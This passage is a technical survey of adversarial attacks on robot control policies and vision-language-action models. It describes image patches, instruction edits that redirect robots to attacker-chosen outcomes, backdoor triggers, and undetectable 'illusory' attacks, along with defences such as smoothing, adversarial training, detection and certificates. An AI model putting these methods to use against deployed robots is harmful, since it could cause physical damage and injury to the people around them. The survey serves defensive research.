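SEBA trains a network to generate perturbations. Because it can't use the victim's gradients, it also trains a "shadow critic", which estimates the return that will follow when the victim acts on an altered image. The generator follows the critic's gradient towards lower returns, while another network penalises images that look altered. A learned world model supplies some of the training data, which reduces the number of real environment steps from 800,000 to 160,000. The attacker still makes 800,000 queries to the victim during training, but none during the attack.

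The table compares SEBA with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps. The last two columns come from a separate targeted test, in which one component of the victim's action had to fall within a chosen range.

| Task | Return, no attack | Return, white-box gradient | Return, SEBA | Range hit, white-box gradient | Range hit, SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
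| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 2 | 61% | 97% |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 36 | 37% | 91% |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 17 | 58% | 96% |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 0.3 | 46% | 93% |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 1 | 77% | 99% |

SEBA did more damage than the gradient attack despite having less access, probably because its critic estimates long-term effects while the gradient attack treats each step separately. Gradients still help an attacker that plans ahead. In Pong, PA-AD, which uses gradients and plans ahead, reduced a Rainbow agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while SEBA reduced it to 3. PA-AD was weaker than SEBA on the robot tasks, but Huang, Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to those tasks themselves.

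The goal in the targeted test is much easier than reaching a state. Each number in an action lies between −1 and 1, and the chosen range is 0.2 wide, so it covers a tenth of the possible actions. An action in Cheetah Run has six numbers, and restricting all six to ranges this narrow would leave one-millionth of the possible actions. If each number fell in its range 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so on 74 per cent of steps, and a plan that needed ten such actions in a row would succeed about 5 per cent of the time.

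The chosen range also stays the same throughout the episode. Bringing a robot to a particular place usually takes different movements at different moments, so an attacker that can hold one joint's command near 0.4 may still be unable to control where the robot goes. The published success rates measure only the action, and they don't include how often an unattacked victim's action would fall in the range anyway.

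### Recordings of safe behaviour

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, by Fan, Jiang and colleagues, gives the attacker much less access. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing the task safely and a copy of the task environment to practise in, but never queries the victim.

From these the attacker trains three networks. A dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation. A substitute policy $\hat\pi$ learns to do the task. A danger score $\hat c$ learns to separate the states in the safe recordings from the states that the substitute visits during its training. At each step of the attack, the attacker solves

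$$\max_{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta_t))\big).$$

This is close to Pham and colleagues' formula, with the substitute in place of the victim and the danger score in place of the distance to a failure state. The attacker therefore pushes the victim towards whatever looks least like the safe recordings, whether or not it is dangerous, rather than towards a state it has chosen.

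The victims were safe-reinforcement-learning agents in five simulated tasks. The cost is the average number of steps per episode on which the victim broke a safety rule, for instance by speeding or leaving a corridor. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The budgets apply to raw sensor values, so not all of them are comparable between tasks.

| Task | Budgets tested | Cost, no attack | Cost, smallest budget | Cost, largest budget |
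|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.1 | 81 | 125 |
| CarRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 257 |
| DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 | 8.7 | 256 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.2 | 27 | 55 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

At the largest budget, the victims in CarRun and DroneRun broke a rule on about 85 per cent of the 300 steps. At smaller budgets in the same two tasks, the attack was much weaker without the victim's gradients. In DroneRun with a budget of 0.10, it caused a cost of 66, compared with 129 for uniform random noise and 267 for the same danger score combined with the victim's gradients. The substitute's gradients were evidently less effective than random noise there. In CarCircle they worked almost as well as the victim's own, with a cost of 97 against 101. Across five tasks with three budgets each, the attack beat random perturbations in 12 of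 15 cases.

Total cost can also understate the damage. When Fan and colleagues raised the DroneCircle budget to 0.20, the victim broke rules on a larger share of its steps, but 94 per cent of its episodes ended early, so the total cost fell.

The attack caused about as much cost with recordings of another safe controller for the same task as with recordings of the victim (a median ratio of 1.03). Keeping the victim's behaviour secret would therefore not help much if recordings of a similar robot were public.

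Fan and colleagues also tested a small physical robot on an indoor track. Under attack with a budget of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives of up to 300 steps, after a median of 93 steps. It never left the track in 20 drives without an attack or in 5 with random noise. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software computes from the camera image and motion sensors, rather than the image itself, so it would have to break into that software first.

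### Robots that copy people

Many current robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, in which a network trains on recordings of people doing a task and learns to output the same actions. An attacker has no reward or critic to use, but the policy still has gradients.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on five kinds of cloned policy in three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to another bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. Two of the five, plain cloning and LSTM-GMM (which adds a memory), are simple. Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate actions and takes the best. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of actions. VQ-BeT uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

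The attacker computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every camera image, much as Hussenot and colleagues did with their fixed mask. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most 16 grey levels. The attack is untargeted because it only increases the policy's error relative to the recorded human actions.

The table gives success rates for the easiest and the hardest task. In the "retrained" columns, the attacker knows the victim's algorithm and architecture but has to compute the perturbation on a separately trained policy.

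| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, white-box | Lift, retrained | Square, no attack | Square, white-box | Square, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 97% | 7% | 77% | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% | 0% | 23% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit | 76% | 69% | 83% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 47% | 97% | 96% | 1% | 12% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 41% | 100% | 59% | 2% | 10% |

Kalra and colleagues report that white-box attacks cut average success across five policies by at least 65 per cent, with a cut of 65 per cent on Lift and about 98 per cent on the other two tasks. The cut was smaller for implicit cloning, which lost only 7 percentage points on Lift. Its success also barely changed on the two harder tasks, because it almost never completed them even without an attack.

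Retraining the policy almost removed the attack's effect on diffusion and VQ-BeT in Lift but not in Square. Fitting a nut onto a rod in Square requires more precise movements than lifting a cube in Lift, so a perturbation that transfers poorly may still be enough to make Square fail. A high transfer rate in Square therefore doesn't imply much control over the robot.

Perturbations computed on a different kind of policy sometimes worked too. Those from the diffusion policy reduced plain cloning's success to 4 per cent on Square, but perturbations from plain cloning left the diffusion policy at 93 per cent. The largest cross-policy cut on Lift, 88 per cent, was against LSTM-GMM, but random noise alone reduced that policy's success from 95 to 41 per cent. All five policies process images with the same type of network, which may help perturbations transfer.

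All of these tests were in simulation, and none measured where the arm went. Bai and colleagues' pictures of walkers controlled by Decision Transformers are still some evidence that an attacker can also choose the behavior of a policy trained on recordings.

### Altered images and vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a large model trained on pictures and text, then train it on robot recordings. OpenVLA, the model attacked most often in these studies, outputs seven numbers per step: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one to open or close it.

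In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA with a small colourful patch in the camera's view. Like the roadside pattern, the patch stays fixed throughout the episode. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and ended each episode at the length of the longest recorded demonstration for its group of tasks.

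The robot failed 23.5 per cent of the time without an attack and 28.3 per cent of the time with a patch of random noise. An untargeted patch designed to cause large errors in movement raised the failure rate to about 100 per cent, and another designed to send the gripper in the wrong direction raised it to about 90 per cent. A targeted patch was meant to hold chosen numbers in the action at zero, for example to stop all movement along one axis. With this patch, the robot failed 68 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on which numbers the patch targeted.

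These last figures don't measure targeted success, because a robot that moves erratically also fails its task. Some separate evidence suggests that the patch worked as intended, since the arm moved less along the chosen axis and larger patches brought its actions closer to the target. The lowest failure rate, 68 per cent, came from targeting a rotation that many of the tasks don't need. An attacker could control such a rotation perfectly and the robot would still finish its task, which this measure would count as a failed attack.

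In the physical test, an untargeted patch attack succeeded in just over 43 per cent of 100 trials with a real arm. Wang and colleagues don't compare this with the arm's failure rate without a patch, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the patch caused.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reran these attacks and several others on LIBERO with three models. The attacks included FreezeVLA, which alters the image to make the robot stop moving, and RoboGCG, which alters the instruction instead of the image.

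| Attack | Altered input | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π₀-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted patch, large errors | Image | Task fails | 100% | 39% | Not tested |
| Untargeted patch, wrong direction | Image | Task fails | 94% | 44% | Not tested |
| Targeted patch | Image | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| FreezeVLA | Image | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| RoboGCG | Instruction | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |

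The first three rows count every failed task as a success for the attacker, including tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and other results in their paper indicate its size. They trained versions of each model with a hidden trigger and tested them without the trigger. OpenVLA failed about 8 to 12 per cent of the time, SpatialVLA 39 to 43 per cent and π₀-fast 22 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough because the modified models may be slightly worse than the originals, but it suggests that the untargeted patches had almost no effect on SpatialVLA and that the targeted patch had almost no effect on π₀-fast.

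It is also unclear how much the targeted patch affected the robot in the physical test. A printed copy was counted as successful in 42.5 per cent of trials with π₀-fast on a real arm, but a version of the model with a hidden trigger failed 40 per cent of the time on the same arm when the trigger was absent.

FreezeVLA's results are harder to explain as ordinary task failure, because a robot that can't do its task usually moves in the wrong way instead of standing still. Freezing is a behaviour the attacker chose, but it is about the simplest one to choose, because the robot only has to stay still at every step and the attacker never has to respond to what it has done.

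Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks they reviewed make robots fail or stay still, and that attacks which make a robot carry out a chosen long sequence of actions remain largely unexplored. Their own method makes a robot do this in 58 per cent of simulated trials on average, and in 50 per cent on the real arm. The attacker adds false recordings to the training data, and training then builds the response to a trigger into the model's weights, so this isn't an observation attack. They argue that changing the weights suits targeted control better because the model can learn a behaviour it didn't have before.

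### Altered instructions

An instruction is also part of the victim's input, so altering it counts as an observation attack. But the victim's images are unaltered, and the attacker's budget is measured in characters rather than pixel changes.

With RoboGCG, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) added text to the instruction to make OpenVLA produce chosen low-level actions, and found that the effect could last for many steps. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) objects that repeating an action isn't the same as completing a task. For example, to put a bowl on a plate, a robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, in that order.

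In this attack, the attacker picks a different final outcome, such as the bowl on the plate when the instruction says to put it on the stove. The attacker looks for a slightly altered instruction that still reads like the original and doesn't mention the plate. The robot receives this text once, before it starts. The attack succeeds only if the robot ends in the chosen state and doesn't complete the original task, so it is fully state-targeted.

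On LIBERO, the attack changed an average of 3.4 characters and succeeded in 83 to 98 per cent of eligible episodes across nine models. Untargeted and targeted success rates were nearly the same. For OpenVLA, the original task failed in 94.6 per cent of episodes and the attacker's chosen outcome occurred in 93.2 per cent. For the other eight models, the two rates differed by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

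Two features of the test make these rates higher than an attacker should expect. An episode was eligible only if the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. OpenVLA managed the attacker's task 69 per cent of the time, so the attack's 92 per cent success rate against it amounts to at most 64 per cent of all episodes. The attacker also tried out its candidate instructions in the same episode that was scored, with the objects in the same starting positions. The test therefore measures how often a suitable instruction exists and how often the search can find it, but not how often an instruction found in one room would work in another.

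These differences also help explain why RoboGCG had no effect on π₀-fast in Li and colleagues' tests, while Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attack succeeded against a model of the same family in 96 per cent of eligible episodes. RoboGCG had to make the arm stay still, whereas the later attack only had to make the model perform tasks it already knew.

That is probably the main reason they succeed. An enchanting attacker has to cause every action on the way to its target. Here, the attacker only has to make the model treat the instruction as a request for another task, which the model then uses its own skill to carry out. If the bowl slips, the robot corrects its grip because it is now trying to reach the plate. The victim's closed-loop behaviour therefore leads to the attacker's target even though the attacker is open-loop.

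Puthumanaillam and colleagues checked this by saving the images the redirected robot received and running the model on them with the plain original instruction and with the plain target instruction. For most of the episode, the attacked robot's actions were closer to those the model produced for the target instruction. When they reset the model's internal response to the altered destination word to its normal value, the first actions no longer resembled the target behaviour. Resetting the responses to other words had little effect.

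They also derive a bound on how far the robot can stray. Let $e_k$ be the difference between its action at step $k$ and the action that the plain target instruction would produce in the same state. After $K$ steps, the distance between the robot's state and the state it would have reached under the plain target instruction is at most

$$L_u\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\alpha^{K-1-k}\,e_k.$$

$L_u$ limits how much a change in action can affect the next state. The growth factor $\alpha$ plays the same role as $L$ in the bound on prediction errors, but it includes the robot's own corrections. A step is one decision by the model, which may cover several movements. With $\alpha=1.1$ and 40 steps, an error at the first step counts about 41 times as much as the same error at the last. If the corrections bring $\alpha$ below 1, the effect of early errors fades.

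Puthumanaillam and colleagues also ran the attack on a real six-jointed arm, using models trained further on recordings from it. The arm usually did the original task when given the normal instruction, but its success rate fell sharply with the altered one.

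## Defences, and why protection against one kind may not cover the other

Developers have two main ways to train an agent to withstand altered observations. Smoothing trains the agent to give similar responses to similar observations, which limits what any attacker can make it do. Adversarial training exposes the agent to an attacker that tries to lower its return, which prepares it mainly for attackers with that goal.

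### Smoothing the policy

Zhang and colleagues based their smoothing method on their bound on lost return. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for any change that perturbations can cause in the victim's action probabilities. One version is for PPO, a policy-gradient method that is common in robotics. A PPO robot typically draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the penalty is

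$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

For each state in the training data, this defence finds the permitted observation that moves the mean action furthest and penalises that shift relative to the policy's randomness. If the action is a single number with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.08 for a shift of 0.2 and 0.32 for a shift of 0.4.

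A gradient search for the worst observation doesn't move if it starts at the true observation, because the shift and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the penalty over all of $B(s)$ and minimise that bound. They call the resulting agent SA-PPO.

For a DQN, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\},$$

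where $a^*$ is the action that the victim prefers on the true observation and $c$ is a small positive constant. The penalty falls until $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ on every permitted picture. Once that holds in a state, $a^*$ is the only inducible action there.

An attacker can still induce many different actions in a robot with continuous actions after its policy is smoothed, but they lie closer to the action it would normally take. Small deviations can still add up over many steps, as they did when the roadside pattern pulled a car off the track. Smoothing can also make the victim perform worse, because some tasks require different actions in very similar states. Zhang and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state against the strongest attacker, so a designer may have to accept a lower return in one state to protect another.

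### Training against an attacker

The simplest form of adversarial training perturbs the victim's observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots, perturbing observations in half of the training steps. The table gives returns without an attack and under the strongest of five untargeted attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Simple adversarial training, no attack | Simple adversarial training, attacked | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, attacked |
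|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 733 | 174 | 42 | 3704 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | 4487 | 2076 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 6401 | 4690 |

The perturbations evidently stopped the robots from learning to move at all. SA-PPO was more robust, and when there was no attack, it also earned more reward than ordinary PPO on two of the three robots.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which comes from the same paper as the SA-RL attack, gives the victim a stronger opponent and trains the two in turn:

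1. Freeze the victim and train an attacking network, as in SA-RL, to make the victim's return as low as possible.
2. Freeze the attacking network and train the victim to earn as much as it can from the false observations.
3. Repeat both steps, so that each side has to respond to the other's latest version.

The procedure aims at

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

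where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the victim's policy $\pi$ under the attack $\nu$. PA-ATLA uses the same loop with PA-AD as the attacker. Training two networks is slow. For the same number of steps on a window-opening task, Yamabe and colleagues needed about 8 hours for ATLA or PA-ATLA, 4 for SA-PPO and 2 for ordinary PPO.

### Goals that the training attacker never pursues

Yamabe and colleagues tested these defences on their ten robot-arm tasks against their imitation attack, SA-RL, PA-AD, the per-step gradient attack and random noise. The table gives the highest reward any of these attacks obtained in the attacker's task, so lower numbers mean better protection. WocaR, Liang and colleagues' method, trains for a high worst-case return and concentrates its smoothing on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. The last column shows Yamabe and colleagues' own defence, which smooths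 early steps most.

| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR | SA-PPO | Time-discounted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4505 | 4378 | 4041 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 671 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4760 | 4858 | 4868 | 4867 | 4 | 4860 |
| Open drawer | 1607 | 1158 | 954 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3409 | 4108 | 4012 | 2829 | 1559 | 1789 |
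| Open faucet | 3031 | 4383 | 2832 | 3012 | 1763 | 1942 |
| Press handle | 4726 | 4302 | 3318 | 3042 | 1888 | 4067 |
| Pull handle | 4268 | 534 | 512 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2043 | 1020 | 992 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3421 | 3277 | 2806 | 1073 | 787 | 712 |
| **Average** | 3234 | 2860 | 2501 | 1687 | 765 | 1500 |
| **Victim's own task, no attack (average)** | 4545 | 4543 | 4082 | 3467 | 3510 | 4244 |

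(The individual figures come from the paper's full results. Its summary of the strongest attacks sometimes gives a lower number, most notably 1928 instead of 4067 for time-discounted smoothing in the handle-pressing task.)

On average, ATLA reduced the attacker's reward by only 12 per cent and PA-ATLA by 23 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for SA-PPO. ATLA even made the victim easier to steer in both faucet tasks. In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training "ineffective" here. That is a little too strong, since the training cut the attacker's reward by almost nine-tenths in the handle-pulling task and by half in the door-locking task. Their paper's conclusion that such victims remain vulnerable in most tasks is fairer. They report only rewards for the defended victims, so we don't know how often those victims completed the attacker's task.

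The reason for the difference is clearest in the loss that a defender would ideally minimise. If $R_{\text{tgt}}$ is the attacker's reward and $J(\pi)$ is the victim's normal return, Yamabe and colleagues write that loss as

$$-J(\pi)+\lambda\left(\max_\nu\mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}[R_{\text{tgt}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{tgt}}]\right).$$

The bracket is the most that an attacker can gain, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to normal performance. Setting $R_{\text{tgt}}=-R$ gives the usual defence against untargeted attacks. A defender who doesn't know $R_{\text{tgt}}$ can't calculate the bracket, but the early-step theorem bounds the attacker's gain for any goal in terms of how much perturbations change the victim's actions. Smoothing reduces that change, so a defender can use it without knowing the goal.

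ATLA trains its attacker to minimise the agent's return. For a robot trained to open a window, this might mean keeping the arm far from the handle. Closing the window is a different behaviour, and its reward isn't the negative of the reward for opening. Training therefore doesn't specifically reward the attacker for making the robot close the window, and the robot may never learn to resist that attack.

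Even perfect training against untargeted attacks can leave a targeted attacker in control. Suppose two roads home are equally fast and safe, and a shopkeeper wants a self-driving car to take the one that passes the shop. An attack that switches the car's route does not lower its return, so ATLA does not train the car to resist it. Smoothing does penalise the switch, because the car's action changes.

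ATLA's attacker would also never try to raise the victim's return, which is what Yamabe and colleagues did with their running robots. Time-discounted smoothing limited that attack. Hopper's reward rose from 1310 to 2190 with smoothing, and from 1405 to 3198 without a defence.

Smoothing also works against untargeted attacks. In a separate test, Yamabe and colleagues fully trained the robots and then attacked them with the original reward reversed. HalfCheetah's return under the strongest attack was 160 without a defence, 2826 with SA-PPO and 2981 with time-discounted smoothing. Hopper benefited less, with returns of 820, 1579 and 1345 respectively.

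### Smoothing the early steps most

Yamabe and colleagues' defence, time-discounted robust training (TDRT), minimises

$$-J(\pi)+\lambda\max_\nu\sum_{s_t}\gamma^t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ makes the penalty weaker at later steps. This is meant to smooth the policy more early in a task, when a changed action can affect the most later steps, and leave it freer to respond precisely near the end. The published pseudocode adds the penalty to a quantity that the training maximises, which would make the victim more sensitive. Given the results, this must be a misprint.

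Yamabe and colleagues report that victims trained with TDRT earned on average 28.2 per cent more reward in their own tasks than those trained with SA-PPO, with comparable robustness. Most of that average comes from two tasks, with gains of 96.5 and 82.5 per cent, and the median gain is about 13 per cent. The largest gain was in a drawer-opening task, where the attacker tried to make the victim close the drawer and TDRT gave no protection. SA-PPO stopped that attack almost completely, but its victim earned a reward of only 2156 for opening the drawer, compared with 4714 for an undefended victim.

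Changing the defence strength $\lambda$ didn't solve this problem. TDRT did not protect the drawer-opening victim at any strength from 0.03 to 0.5. For SA-PPO, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the attacker's reward from 4809 to 5 but also cut the victim's reward from 4129 to 2183. To open the drawer, the robot may need the same sensitivity to its observations that the attacker uses to make it close the drawer.

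Comparing the two methods at the same $\lambda$ also mixes up when the smoothing happens with how much there is. If an episode has 500 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, TDRT's average weight is about 0.2. With $\lambda=0.3$, it then applies roughly as much total smoothing as SA-PPO would with $\lambda=0.06$. Yamabe and colleagues tested SA-PPO at 0.03 and 0.1, on either side of that value:

| Attacker's task | SA-PPO, $\lambda=0.03$ | SA-PPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | TDRT, $\lambda=0.3$ |
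|---|---|---|---|
| Close window: attacker's reward | 1452 | 987 | 482 |
| Close window: victim's own reward, no attack | 4482 | 4324 | 4412 |
| Open drawer: attacker's reward | 809 | 823 | 378 |
| Open drawer: victim's own reward, no attack | 4799 | 4801 | 4802 |

With roughly equal total smoothing, TDRT halved the attacker's reward in these two tasks without hurting the victim's normal performance. This is better evidence for smoothing early steps than the 28.2 per cent figure. In the window-opening task, TDRT was about as robust as SA-PPO with $\lambda=0.1$ and earned 4 per cent more reward.

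TDRT's policy doesn't receive the time step as an input, so the training protects the kinds of state that occur early in an episode. A walking robot passes through similar poses throughout an episode, so the discount may mostly just weaken the smoothing. An attacker who waits until late in a task, or who cares only about the final state, would attack where the policy is least smooth. Yamabe and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

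### Practising against targeted attackers

Adversarial training can also use a targeted attacker, as Bai and colleagues did with two variants of their RAT attack. RAT-ATLA trains the victim and a RAT attacker in turn. RAT-WocaR estimates how much reward the intention policy could collect and trains the victim to reduce it, without training a separate attacker. The table gives the victims' reward under attack, averaged over RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. Higher is better for the defender.

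| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock door | 560 | 497 | 668 | 607 |
| Unlock door | 385 | 392 | 615 | 559 |
| Open faucet | 543 | 466 | 466 | 1541 |
| Close faucet | 825 | 579 | 947 | 2052 |

RAT-WocaR clearly helped in the faucet tasks, while RAT-ATLA did no better than PA-ATLA at opening the faucet. Bai and colleagues call the improvements substantial, but the rewards remain low. In Yamabe and colleagues' experiments, agents trained directly for these tasks earned rewards of about 3,800 to 4,800, though with a different training method. The table also doesn't show how often the attacker got the behaviour it wanted. A victim trained to resist one targeted attacker may still be vulnerable to another, so the defender has to guess the attacker's goal or train against many possible goals.

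*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* gives similar evidence from tests on six hardened versions of the safe controllers it attacked. Smoothing with a penalty like Zhang and colleagues' made the attack less damaging to safety, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The paper also tested contaminating the demonstrations the attacker learns from, with mixed results. Even reliable contamination would have limited value, because the attacker can use recordings of another safe controller instead.

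### Detecting an attack

A defender can also leave the policy unchanged and look for signs of tampering. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) does this with frame prediction, which the enchanting attack uses for planning. A model predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then computes action probabilities for the predicted and received frames, and a large difference between them raises an alarm. The agent can keep playing by using the predicted frame.

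Detection should be harder to avoid for an attacker with a distant target, who has to alter more frames. Suppose the detector catches each altered frame with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An untargeted attack that needs two altered frames escapes detection 64 per cent of the time, while a targeted attack that needs 24 escapes only 0.5 per cent of the time. In games with many random enemies, though, the detector's predictions could be poor enough to cause false alarms.

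An attacker can respond by making the false observations consistent with one another over time. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer et al., 2022) limits the statistical difference between the histories of observations and actions that the victim experiences with and without the attack. If the difference is zero, no test on those histories can reveal the attack, however many episodes the defender collects.

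A variation on the five-cell corridor shows how much harm is possible under this constraint. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be at either end, and the victim doesn't observe it but follows a sign that points to it. An untargeted attacker can reverse the sign in every episode. The sign still points each way half the time and every step looks normal, but the victim always walks to the wrong end.

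An attacker who wants the victim in cell 0 is much worse off. To bring it there every time, the attacker would have to make the sign always point left, which a defender would soon notice. If the sign points left only half the time, the victim reaches cell 0 in half of the episodes, as often as without an attack. The attacker can choose which episodes those are, which may be valuable, but can't increase their number. An attacker who accepts a small risk of detection can do a little better, because 60 left-pointing signs in 100 episodes are only two standard deviations above the expected 50.

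A perfectly undetectable attack can't change how often the victim takes each sequence of actions. For example, it couldn't make a robot arm freeze if the arm always moves during normal operation. It can still cause great harm by making the victim take normal actions in the wrong situation.

Some defences try to remove the perturbation instead of detecting it. Yamabe and colleagues describe methods that use a diffusion model to reconstruct the clean observation before the policy acts. These methods don't depend on the attacker's goal, and a defender can combine them with smoothing, but they need extra computation at every step.

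### What a certificate guarantees

A victim that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified defences instead provide a proof about either the victim's return or its actions, and the two kinds of proof have different consequences for a targeted attacker.

Some certificates guarantee a minimum return under any attack within the budget. Such a guarantee restricts a targeted attacker only if reaching the target lowers the victim's return. In the original corridor without discounting, a guaranteed expected return of 0.5 means that the victim reaches cell 4 at least half the time, so no attacker within the budget can bring it to cell 0 more than half the time. If both ends gave the same reward, the victim could earn the maximum return even if the attacker chose which end it reached. A guaranteed minimum return also gives no protection against an attacker that makes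 a car drive too fast when doing so earns more reward.

Certificates for individual actions, such as those behind Zhang and colleagues' action certification rate, rule out both targeted and untargeted attacks at each step they cover. If they cover every state the victim can reach without an attack, an attack can't lead it to any other state.

An agent with a certification rate of 95 per cent can still be vulnerable to a targeted attack. In a 100-step episode, the proof can't rule out a changed action at five of the steps. One of those steps may determine whether the victim heads towards the attacker's target, and a changed action there may take the victim into states that the certified episodes never visited.
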